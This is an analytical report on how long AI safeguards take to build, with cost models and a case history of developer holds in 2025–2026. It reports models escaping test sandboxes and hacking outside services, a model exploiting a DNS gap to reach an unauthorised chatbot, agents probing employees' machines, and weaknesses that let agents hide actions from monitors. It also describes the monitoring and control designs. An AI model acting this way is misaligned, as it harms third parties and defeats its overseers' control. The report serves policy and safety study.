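According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't designed to stop criminal syndicates, a company's own employees or states. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, by Nevo's reading, didn't commit the company to any concrete security measures even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company can do more than it promises. But if a framework requires only SL2 and the developer already has it, reaching the framework's capability threshold doesn't cause a pause, even though SL5 would take years to build.

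Anthropic and OpenAI can't plausibly say that they didn't know which parts were slow. Security staff from both companies, including OpenAI's head of security, contributed to the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, who note that the contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

### When the safeguard is a research result

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A developer can't draw up a plan for producing one, as it can for a building or a set of misuse classifiers. One such safeguard was the written case that Anthropic's 2025 policy required about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

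The most direct way to show that a model is safe would be to establish that it has no dangerous goals. But a model that behaves well in every test might do so because it is safe or because it has recognised the tests, and the developer needs a reliable way to tell the difference. Until researchers find one, nobody knows how long the safeguard will take to build, and extra money can't guarantee a date.

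Suppose researchers have a one in four chance each year of getting the result that a safety case needs, however long they have already been trying. A developer that starts two years before the trigger has a 44% chance of being ready in time. If it isn't ready by then, its expected wait is still four years, the same as on the day it started, so the head start hasn't shortened it. Two years of construction, by contrast, would bring a building two years nearer to completion. In real research the odds probably improve somewhat over time, since failed attempts usually teach people something. But the example also assumes that the result exists to be found.

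Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in January 2025 that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI is only a few years away. If he is right, a developer that has promised not to proceed without one will have to pause without knowing when it can resume. Keeping staff and investors patient would be hard, much harder than during a two-year construction project with visible progress.

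The standard for a safety case is also easier to lower than the standard for a building. An engineer can measure whether a room blocks radio signals by the required amount, but someone has to judge whether an argument about a model's goals is good enough. Under a voluntary framework, the people judging it may work for the company that is waiting for the safety case. The lead time therefore depends partly on how demanding they are, and a company willing to accept a weak safety case could have one within weeks.

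A developer can instead try to argue that the model couldn't do serious damage even if it tried. This is more like a construction project, because the argument depends on isolation, monitoring and limits on what the model can access. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a disloyal insider and say that the defences against it overlap substantially with those against hostile states, although their first version includes no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models. A developer that had already built for SL5 would have much of the evidence it needs, but any other developer would have to wait for the buildings and chips that SL5 requires.

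An argument from containment also goes out of date. Thiergart doesn't believe that any system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, and sees strong containment as a way to gain time to find better solutions. Each more capable model would need a new argument, and at some point the old defences would no longer support one. Any safety case has a milder version of this problem, because part of the evidence has to come from tests on the model itself. A developer therefore can't finish the case before the model exists, even if all the research behind it is complete.

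AI systems might speed up the research, as they already do other software work. But Thiergart and colleagues list research sabotage among the things a misaligned model might attempt. If a developer uses its newest model to help prove that the same model is safe, people have to check the work, and checking may take much of the time the model saved.

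## When a developer has reason to build early

Security that takes two to four years to build will be ready at the trigger only if a developer pays for it years ahead, knowing it may never be needed. The developer has to weigh that cost against the risk of a hold later. This report's calculation below illustrates the choice, using invented figures except where a source is named.

### The cost of an early start and the cost of a hold

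Starting a month earlier costs c, and each month of hold costs V. The probability that the requirement will apply and that the developer will obey it is p. With head start H and lead time L as before, the developer's expected cost is

cH + pV × E[max(0, L − H)]

where E means the average over all the lead times that the safeguard might turn out to have.

One more month of head start costs c whatever happens. It saves a month of hold only if the safeguard would otherwise still be unfinished at the trigger, and on average that month is worth pV. The developer should therefore keep moving the start earlier until the two sides balance:

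P(L > H) = c / (pV)

The left side is the probability that the safeguard takes longer than the head start. If pV is below c, even a month of early work that is certain to shorten the hold isn't worthwhile, so the developer builds nothing before the trigger.

Suppose the safeguard is equally likely to take any time from 12 to 36 months, each month early costs $50 million, and each month on hold costs $2 billion.

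| Probability that the rule applies and the developer obeys it (p) | Best head start | Chance of a hold, if the developer obeys | Average hold, if the developer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35.4 months | 2.5% | About 5 hours |
| 10% | 30 months | 25% | 0.75 months |
| 5% | 24 months | 50% | 3 months |
| 3% | 16 months | 83% | 8.3 months |
| 2% | None | 100% | 24 months |

A developer can be quite sceptical about its own rule and still start early. At 10% it spends $1.5 billion on the head start and expects to lose another $150 million to holds, while waiting for the trigger would cost it an expected $4.8 billion. At the bottom of the table, however, the head start drops abruptly to zero. The safeguard takes at least 12 months, so each of the first 12 months of head start is certain to shorten the hold by a month, and all 12 become worth paying for at the same point, p = 2.5%. A company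 that puts the chance at 3% therefore starts 16 months ahead, while one that puts it at 2% waits for the trigger.

Developers can't start before they have warning. With 24 months of warning, the developers at 100% and 10% both start immediately, though they would prefer to start even earlier. They face a hold of up to 12 months, with an average of 3. With 12 months of warning, as in the earlier example of three four-month doublings, the hold could last up to 24 months, with an average of 12. Raising the cost of a hold wouldn't make these developers start sooner, because they already start at the first sign.

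### What a month of hold costs

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.6 billion a month, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. By the end of October, its run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, was about $81 billion, or nearly $7 billion a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If Anthropic held back a new model, it could keep selling the models it had already released, so it would mostly lose growth rather than this existing income.

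OpenAI's autumn revenue gives a rough idea of how much growth that could be. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, had a lacklustre debut and that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast for the quarter. The shortfall is around $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month, after only two months without growth. OpenAI did release a model, though a weak one, and sales may have stalled for other reasons too, but V in the low billions looks plausible for a company of this size.

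Computing power adds to the cost of a hold on training because developers commit to it years ahead. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Of that, $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of about $9 billion a month. If a hold left a fifth of the computing power idle, the company would waste about $1.8 billion a month, though it could rent some out or use it to serve customers.

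The calculation also treats every month of hold as equally harmful to the developer, which is unlikely. A leading developer loses sales for the first few months, but at some point it loses the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's best developers stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) likewise allows the leader a pause of about 12 months before the follower overtakes, but it takes a 12-month catch-up time as an input, so its result doesn't independently confirm the estimate. The gap may be much shorter between two American companies.

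A developer has a strong reason to start early if a hold becomes more expensive in its later months. Suppose each of the first 12 months costs $1 billion and each later month costs $5 billion because a rival has moved ahead. At p = 4%, a developer that expected every month to cost $1 billion would build nothing in advance, but one that expected the increase would start about 20 months before the trigger.

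### What an early start costs

The $50 million a month in the example would pay for designers, security planning and negotiations with chip makers. Building full-scale SL5 data centres would cost far more. If one company had to pay $20 billion, the low end of Nevo's estimate, over two years, it would spend about $830 million a month.

Only part of that belongs in c, because a developer that turns out to need the building has to pay for it eventually. Apart from interest, an early start wastes money only if the requirement never applies or the developer doesn't obey it, so the expected waste per early month is (1 − p) × $830 million. With V at $2 billion, the expected saving is greater than this only if p is above about 29%. For construction on this scale, the developer at 10%, which started 30 months ahead in the table, wouldn't start early at all.

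Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, gave a higher figure. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. If Anthropic now spends roughly what it earns, a third is nearly $1.9 billion a month, and building early would pay off only if p were close to 50%. Ladish said he had no well-calibrated estimate, and he was speaking when these companies were far smaller. The cost of guards and walls doesn't rise with a company's revenue, although shielding more computers does cost more.

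Building safeguards also takes engineers' time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, safety and related work in autumn 2026, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Anthropic was postponing a large training run at the time. An engineer who builds safeguards two years early is unavailable for other research. During a hold, some of that research has stopped, so the company gives up less of it by assigning the same engineer to safeguards. This gives a developer some reason to leave labour-intensive safeguards until late, but it doesn't apply to construction, which mostly needs other people.

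An early builder may also build the wrong thing, because the draft SL5 standard isn't final. If there is a 50% chance that a change in the standard will make early work useless, each early month is worth half as much. In the original example with p at 10%, this reduces the best head start from 30 months to 24.

Given these costs, a company has reason to start with the slow, inexpensive work. It can ask for security features in a future chip, or choose a site suitable for shielding, without paying for a finished facility or slowing its researchers.

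### Whether the developer expects to obey

A company pays for a hold only if a model reaches the threshold, the company acknowledges it, the rule is still in force, and managers follow the rule. If a model is 80% likely to reach the threshold, the company is certain to acknowledge it and keep the rule, and there is an even chance that managers follow it, then p is 40%. If there is also an even chance that the company has weakened the rule by then, p is 20%, which is too low to justify construction at $830 million a month.

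Karnofsky's view implies a much lower p for long holds. He doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Companies have accepted short holds. OpenAI held up training runs in August 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next large run by at least six weeks that autumn. These holds lasted weeks, so they support a fairly high p for a safeguard that is nearly ready but provide little evidence about one that is two years away.

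A company's own delay can also lower p. Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (1999), studied environmental rules that work only if firms first make irreversible investments to reduce the cost of compliance. A firm may refuse to invest in order to force the regulator to abandon the rule. They found that a tax on emissions may not solve this problem, whereas tradable permits can. Under a voluntary framework the developer is also the regulator, so it can abandon the rule itself. Even without planning to, it could reach the trigger unprepared, find that compliance would take years, and decide that the rule was unreasonable.

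To include this possibility in the cost calculation, suppose the trigger is certain to come and the company has 24 months of warning. The company can abandon the rule at the trigger, but it would lose $10 billion through damaged trust and departing staff. As before, each month of early work costs $50 million and each month of hold costs $2 billion.

| Lead time | Cost of starting at the first sign and obeying | What the company does |
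|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $1.2 billion | Builds early |
| 28 months | $9.2 billion | Builds early and accepts a 4-month hold |
| 36 months | $25.2 billion | Builds nothing early and abandons the rule |

If the lead time is longer than 28.4 months, the company expects to abandon the rule, so it has no reason to spend anything preparing for it. It would therefore do no early work on a safeguard that takes eight months longer than one it would build. A legal penalty would raise the $10 billion and move the limit beyond 28.4 months.

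Karnofsky says he saw something close to this. He thinks a target produces the most effort when it is "ambitious but achievable". His best example is Anthropic's work to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Many teams with different managers and priorities had to cooperate. Engineers had to fit classifiers into the live service and keep their running costs low, and others had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked. Anthropic also had to get the companies that host its models to run the same protections. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same level of protection without something like its policy. Its preparations for ASL-4, where the goal looked out of reach, lacked that urgency.

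Karnofsky cannot compare Anthropic with a similar company that lacked such a policy, and he is unsure whether the protections were worth all the effort. Still, his account is plausible, and it describes an internal pressure that the calculation leaves out. He attributes most of the policy's effect to everyone at Anthropic knowing that a goal was public and had the leadership's support, so that anyone who endangered it met resistance. If he is right, a team may build a safeguard early because its managers will ask about it at the next review, even if nobody in the company expects a pause.

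A target chosen because a company can achieve it may not provide the protection the danger requires. If states would steal a model and SL3 can't stop them, an achievable SL3 target leaves the model exposed. The company also judges for itself what it can achieve, and it has an obvious interest in setting the target low. Karnofsky would reply that an impossible target doesn't protect the model either. A company can keep the harder goal by breaking it into parts. Reaching SL5 by 2028 may be hopeless for a single company, but its managers can make sure this year that any new site they choose can be shielded.

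### Harm that falls on others, and rivals who don't pay

V includes only the developer's own losses. Nevo gives the example of a foreign power that plants a hidden back door in an AI system for use in a future war. The country could suffer badly, but the company's profits would be unaffected until the war. Suppose weak security causes expected losses of $1 billion a month to everyone outside the company. A government that counted those losses would pay $50 million a month to prevent them, but they would not count toward the company's V.

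A developer also has its own secrets to protect, which may be a reason to build early even if it never expects to obey the rule. Suppose partly finished security already prevents thefts that would cost the developer an average of $30 million a month. The net cost of an early month then falls from $50 million to $20 million, and the developer at p = 2%, which built nothing before, now starts 24 months ahead.

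Ladish accepted this argument up to a point. He thought that commercial incentives might take companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. When he worked at Anthropic in 2022, its security team was two people working part-time. By early 2024 it had a few dozen. Much of this growth happened before any of Anthropic's models triggered the ASL-3 standard, so a company will clearly build some security in advance. It is impossible to say how much of the growth came from fear of theft and how much from the policy Anthropic adopted in September 2023.

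His doubt about SL5 seems right, because the extra security at that level guards against attacks that may do the company relatively little commercial harm. An industrial spy might pass a stolen model to a direct competitor, whereas an intelligence agency might use it for its own hacking without the company's customers ever knowing. There are exceptions, such as a state that gives the stolen model to a domestic AI company. Even a strong incentive doesn't guarantee success. Ladish points out that the US government had every reason to protect the designs for the F-35 fighter, but China stole them, partly by attacking contractors with weaker defences.

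Nevo's other argument concerns competition. A company that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals don't. Ladish calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would be better off if all paid, but each does better by not paying. In the calculation, though, competition has opposing effects. It raises c, but it also raises V, because a hold is more expensive when a rival is close behind. If competition doubles V to $4 billion, the best head start at p = 10% increases from 30 months to 33. Fear of rivals should therefore lead a company that intends to keep its rule to build earlier.

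The effect reverses if competition also makes the company less likely to keep the rule. Suppose V doubles but p falls from 10% to 1%. Then pV is only $40 million, less than the cost of an early month, and the company builds nothing. This seems the more likely outcome for safeguards with long lead times, since a close rival also gives the company a good excuse to abandon the rule. A company under pressure would probably hurry to finish a classifier that needs only another month of work.

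### What formal models of AI races add

Economists and AI researchers have modelled this competition mathematically. Most of their models leave out when a company starts building a safeguard, but they help explain why c, V and p take the values they do.

One of the earliest models, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, assumes that safety slows a company down. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each company has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, and whichever is fastest after the slowdown from safety wins. Each can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same. Companies give up less safety when their capabilities vary widely, because a small loss of speed is then less likely to change the winner. The companies choose only once, so none can avoid the slowdown by preparing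 a safeguard in advance.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that can invest in both safety and performance. When the two conflict strongly, making computing cheaper for the weaker company narrows the gap between rivals and leads both to cut corners on safety. In the model, it is better to subsidise the stronger company until it can win and still be safe. A big lead would likewise make it easier for a company to build safeguards early, but the company would also lose less from a hold and so have less need to build early.

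There is also limited experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A rival's choice in one round strongly predicted the player's own choice in the next. Volunteers in a game may not act as a company's board would, but the pattern fits Nevo's worry that one company's neglect spreads to others.

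#### Does greater danger make companies more careful?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared risk of catastrophe doesn't deter developers from deploying early. In his model, two players decide when to deploy an extremely powerful AI, and the winner takes nearly everything. If the AI causes a catastrophe, both players suffer equally, whoever deployed it. Each player compares the value of going first with the value of going second, and the catastrophe cancels out because it reduces both by the same amount. Players therefore deploy even when they expect a net loss, and a larger possible catastrophe widens the range of cases in which they deploy at an expected loss.

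Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion using a model in which two firms continuously choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high enough, racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by choosing a different speed.

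The disagreement is about what a pause achieves. Tan assumes that the player who waits faces the same chance of ruin, so waiting gives no protection. For Fudenberg and Koh, a pause by the leader lets safety catch up and lowers the risk for both. Tan's assumption fits a company that thinks a careless rival is about to cause the same disaster, and such a company will see little point in either a hold or an early safeguard. The assumption fits badly if the leader is well ahead, or if the danger comes from someone stealing the leader's own model.

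In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a leading firm pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, both pause if they aren't too far above the threshold, but race if they are. A leading developer might follow its rule while its lead lasts and then reconsider, which makes a 24-month hold much less credible than a 4-month one. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. Firms can't speed up that progress in the model, but the result suggests that building safeguards early could help a company keep its promise as well as shorten the hold. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

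#### How much of the haste comes from competition?

Gan (2026) tries to measure this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies race from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They take 18 months when they compete, but would take 69 under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. They hurry because they are impatient, because each bears only part of the risk it adds, and because there is a prize for arriving first. Gan finds that impatience and shared risk together can't explain such a fast race, so the prize has to explain the rest.

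Some of this result follows from how Gan set up the calculation. He took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's scenario, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and then adjusted the strength of the competition until companies chose that speed. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the prize matters less. Gan also keeps safety effort fixed, so no company in the model can build early. But one finding bears directly on V. If a single company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so it doesn't recover most of the ground it loses.

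#### When should the safety work happen?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is the only one of these models that addresses when a company should do its safety research. The company must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit and may delay its progress by at most 12 months. In Gan's scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit without any safety research. If the company put all its computing power into safety, it could halve the risk every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months to get below the limit. The company therefore can't wait until the final model exists to start this work, because it would then have to exceed either the risk limit or the 12-month delay.

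Gan therefore examines a plan in which the company does safety research before development. This loses less time than it seems to, because the company's computing power keeps growing while it waits. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year. A company that starts development a year late can therefore follow its original path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put much of the rest into more safety research. The version with the smallest loss to customers begins with 7.5 months of safety work and reduces the value they receive over five years by 4.1%.

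The plan assumes that what researchers learn from current models will still protect later ones. If that knowledge goes out of date, early work is worth less. Waiting may also make the research more productive, because better models could help with it. But a company can't use later research to undo a risk it has already taken. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so a real company can't use Gan's figures to decide how long to spend on safety first. Gan's rivals also don't react to the delay, so the only competitive pressure in the model is the 12-month limit.

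## What happened when thresholds were reached in 2025 and 2026

No developer has yet reported a hold of a year or more like those in the examples. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced at least five times that a model had reached a capability threshold, or that they couldn't show it was below one. Only one of the five, OpenAI's finding about its Astra model in August 2026, led to an announced stop in development. Most of the other stops in this period followed security incidents, and an incident also explains part of the Astra delay.

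The table lists the main cases by trigger date. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data.

| Case and trigger date | Cause | Already built | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first weapons threshold (May 22, 2025) | Threshold | ASL-3 protections | Nothing announced | No hold | – |
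| OpenAI, High in biology (July 17, 2025) | Threshold | Misuse safeguards | Nothing announced | No hold | – |
| OpenAI, High in hacking (February 5, 2026) | Threshold | Misuse safeguards | Nothing announced | No hold | – |
| Anthropic, Mythos (February 2026) | Hacking ability, no formal threshold | Unclear | General release | About 4 months | A more restricted version |
| OpenAI, long-running model (before July 20, 2026) | Incidents in internal use | Tests that missed the problem | Internal access | Unclear | New tests and monitoring |
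| OpenAI, RL training (July 2026) | Incident | Sandboxes, partial monitoring | RL on models meant for release | 2 weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest RL run (July or early August 2026) | Incident and threshold | The same, partly upgraded | One large run | Probably 3 to 6 weeks | New security and safety requirements |
| OpenAI, Astra at Critical (August 6, 2026) | Threshold | Safeguards for High | Astra work below the new standard, and release | 28 days until release, longer for some work | Stronger safeguards |
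| Anthropic, RL environments (summer 2026) | Incidents | Test isolation that failed | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI, most capable models (September 20, 2026) | Incident | Upgraded isolation and monitoring | RL and internal use | 11 days | Repairs, no live internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (September 28, 2026) | Failed test | Astra's safeguards | Release | Never released | Successor 50 days later |
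| OpenAI, High in self-improvement (November 17, 2026) | Threshold | Isolation, monitoring, emergency stop | Wider internal use | Unclear | Tests and stronger controls |
| Anthropic, next model (November 2026) | New standard, no formal threshold | Security below the new standard | Pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Due to end in January 2027 |

### Three thresholds that stopped nothing

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. It applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone make a weapon, though it had not established this. Teams had been building the protections since at least October 2024, seven months earlier. In February 2025, when it released its previous model, Anthropic publicly warned that the next one might well need them. It announced no delay to the release of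 Claude Opus 4.

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. The amended policy no longer required protection against employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. These insiders are in the best position to steal a model, and RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disloyal employees. If Anthropic hadn't finished its defences against them, the earlier wording could have delayed the release. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the amendment avoided a delay or only clarified what the company had always intended.

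OpenAI's two High designations caused no announced delay either. In June 2025, OpenAI said its models were approaching High capability in biology and described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was adding. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology from the first day. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in hacking ability from the first day. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each launch since then.

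No hold appears in these cases partly because of how the companies date the trigger. Each announced its finding at release, when the safeguards were already working. Developers choose when to announce a finding, so they can wait until the announcement won't embarrass them. Staff had tested the model before release, and if they delayed the release while engineers finished a classifier, nobody outside the company would know.

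### Astra in August 2026

On the night of August 6, 2026, after several days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this finding the next day. It had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only at High.

OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. Work that already met these controls could continue. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra whenever it acted as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks, including during training.

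According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had told the government it planned to delay Astra's release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many Astra jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments, and OpenAI moved safety research first.

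OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1 it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Release began on September 3, although OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of the month.

The large run resumed 22 days after the August 6 finding. The formal Critical rating came four days later, on day 26, and the release began on day 28.

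### How much of the delay the threshold caused

News reports gave different reasons for the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Fortune (2026) linked it to a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. SiliconANGLE presented the pause as a response to the Critical finding.

The dates support Fortune's account. OpenAI's August 18 post describes the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause had ended by then, it must have begun by August 4, two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI also wrote in September that it had paused this training after the July incident to strengthen its research systems. Early test results may already have worried some people at the company, but the conclusion came too late to have caused the pause.

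OpenAI says that immediately after the incident it also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

The threshold more clearly caused the halt to Astra work that didn't meet the new controls and the delay to Astra's release. The release began 28 days after the finding, so the finding delayed it by at most four weeks. The delay may have been much shorter, since the planned release date wasn't public and some of the wait may have overlapped with work OpenAI had to do anyway.

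The large run is a mixed case. OpenAI intended it for future versions of Astra, so holding it back didn't delay the version released in September. The hold probably began with the two-week pause, in which case it lasted at least 24 days, up to 22 of them after the finding. But the run had to wait for safer training environments, which OpenAI was already working on because of the incident. It could have stayed on hold almost as long if Astra had turned out to be harmless.

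The incident may have shortened the hold that the threshold caused. By August 6, OpenAI had been strengthening its research systems for about three weeks. The large run was then held for another three weeks, so the formula D = L − H gives a lead time of roughly six weeks. If OpenAI had started only after the finding and worked at the same speed, it would have finished in mid-September or later.

### A standard written during the hold

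Six weeks is much shorter than the two to four years SL5 would probably take. OpenAI could meet its requirements this quickly because they were mainly better sandboxes, network controls, monitoring and further model training. If OpenAI had decided that the weights of a Critical model needed SL5 protection, it would have had to delay Astra for years.

OpenAI was free to choose the easier standard because its April 2025 framework required only sufficient safeguards at Critical, without specifying them. An internal safety group recommends which safeguards would be sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, overseen by a board committee. When the finding came, the company still had to turn this general requirement into specific controls. According to the August 18 post, it defined the new security requirements in the weeks after the July incident and started to put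 them in place. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) took the promised revision of the framework as an admission that the existing one was out of date.

On September 1, OpenAI published test results to support its claim that the safeguards were adequate. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol, with its normal safeguards off, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

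These are large improvements, though OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and the April 2025 framework set no pass mark for them. If a model refuses 91.5% of such requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 59% chance of getting past it at least once. The actual risk is lower because OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring to catch what the model misses, but outsiders can't tell how much lower.

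A reasonable argument for settling the details late is that a detailed standard written in April 2025 might have focused on the wrong dangers, because OpenAI hadn't yet seen its own agents break out of a test and attack another company. But if the company defines the standard during the hold, it also decides how long the hold will last, while every additional week costs it money.

On September 28, a month after the large run resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It gave initial guidelines and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. Full safety cases, like those used in aviation, were still a goal.

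Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the slowdowns at the two companies were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### The controls fail in September

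Within three weeks, an incident at OpenAI gave some support to Adler's second complaint. On September 20, 23 days after the large run resumed, an internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet addresses, and used it to consult an outside chatbot, which its task didn't authorise. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models.

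In August, OpenAI said that it designed its network controls so that no single compromise could open a route to the internet. In September, one badly configured service opened one. The new controls may not have reached that part of the system yet, or they may not have worked as intended. OpenAI has since added blocks in two separate layers, either of which would have stopped the model.

Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But the run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop that staff expected didn't happen, which caused confusion.

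Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the research environments, and gave them code and hints. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents used previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The company also says it found no route that an agent could trivially exploit while evading the monitors. Engineers fixed the weaknesses, and training resumed on October 1, 11 days after it stopped.

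Models in training now use stored copies of web pages and have no live internet access. Exame notes that the systems still aren't physically disconnected, as they would be at SL5, and that OpenAI accepts that future models may find other gaps.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

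A developer can't plan for this kind of hold by starting safeguard work earlier. The formula for the hold assumes that a finished safeguard works. If the safeguard has an unnoticed flaw, the company continues as though D were zero until an incident exposes the flaw, then has to stop without warning while engineers find the cause. Between the middle of July and October 1, OpenAI held up some or all of its frontier reinforcement learning for at least 35 of about 80 days, counting the hold on the large run. Both stops began after incidents, although the Astra finding may have prolonged the first.

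### What monitoring costs after the hold

The monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August still uses computing power, although the holds have ended. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which check the model's reasoning and actions for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered it.

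OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference computing that it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to adjusting its weights. With a fixed number of chips, work that used to take 100 hours now takes 120, so the company completes about 17% less of it in the same time. Over a year, that equals a two-month hold on the monitored work, or about twice the time between the Astra finding and the release. The slowdown for the company as a whole is smaller, because much of its computing power goes to other things.

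Most of this expense probably isn't due to the Critical threshold. OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and Sol was only at High. The August finding extended the requirement to every other use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the July incident through it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but engineers who already know how an attack happened can more easily build a system to catch it.

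### Other stops caused by models' behaviour

OpenAI had withdrawn a model from limited internal use before the July incident became public. The model was designed to work on a task for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that it failed in ways the company's tests hadn't revealed. In one case described by IT Brief New Zealand, the model found that a resource was missing and tried to log in to other live machines belonging to the same user. It also probed other employees' machines, unsuccessfully and without a sound reason. OpenAI created new tests and added monitoring, and it had resumed limited access several weeks before it described the problem.

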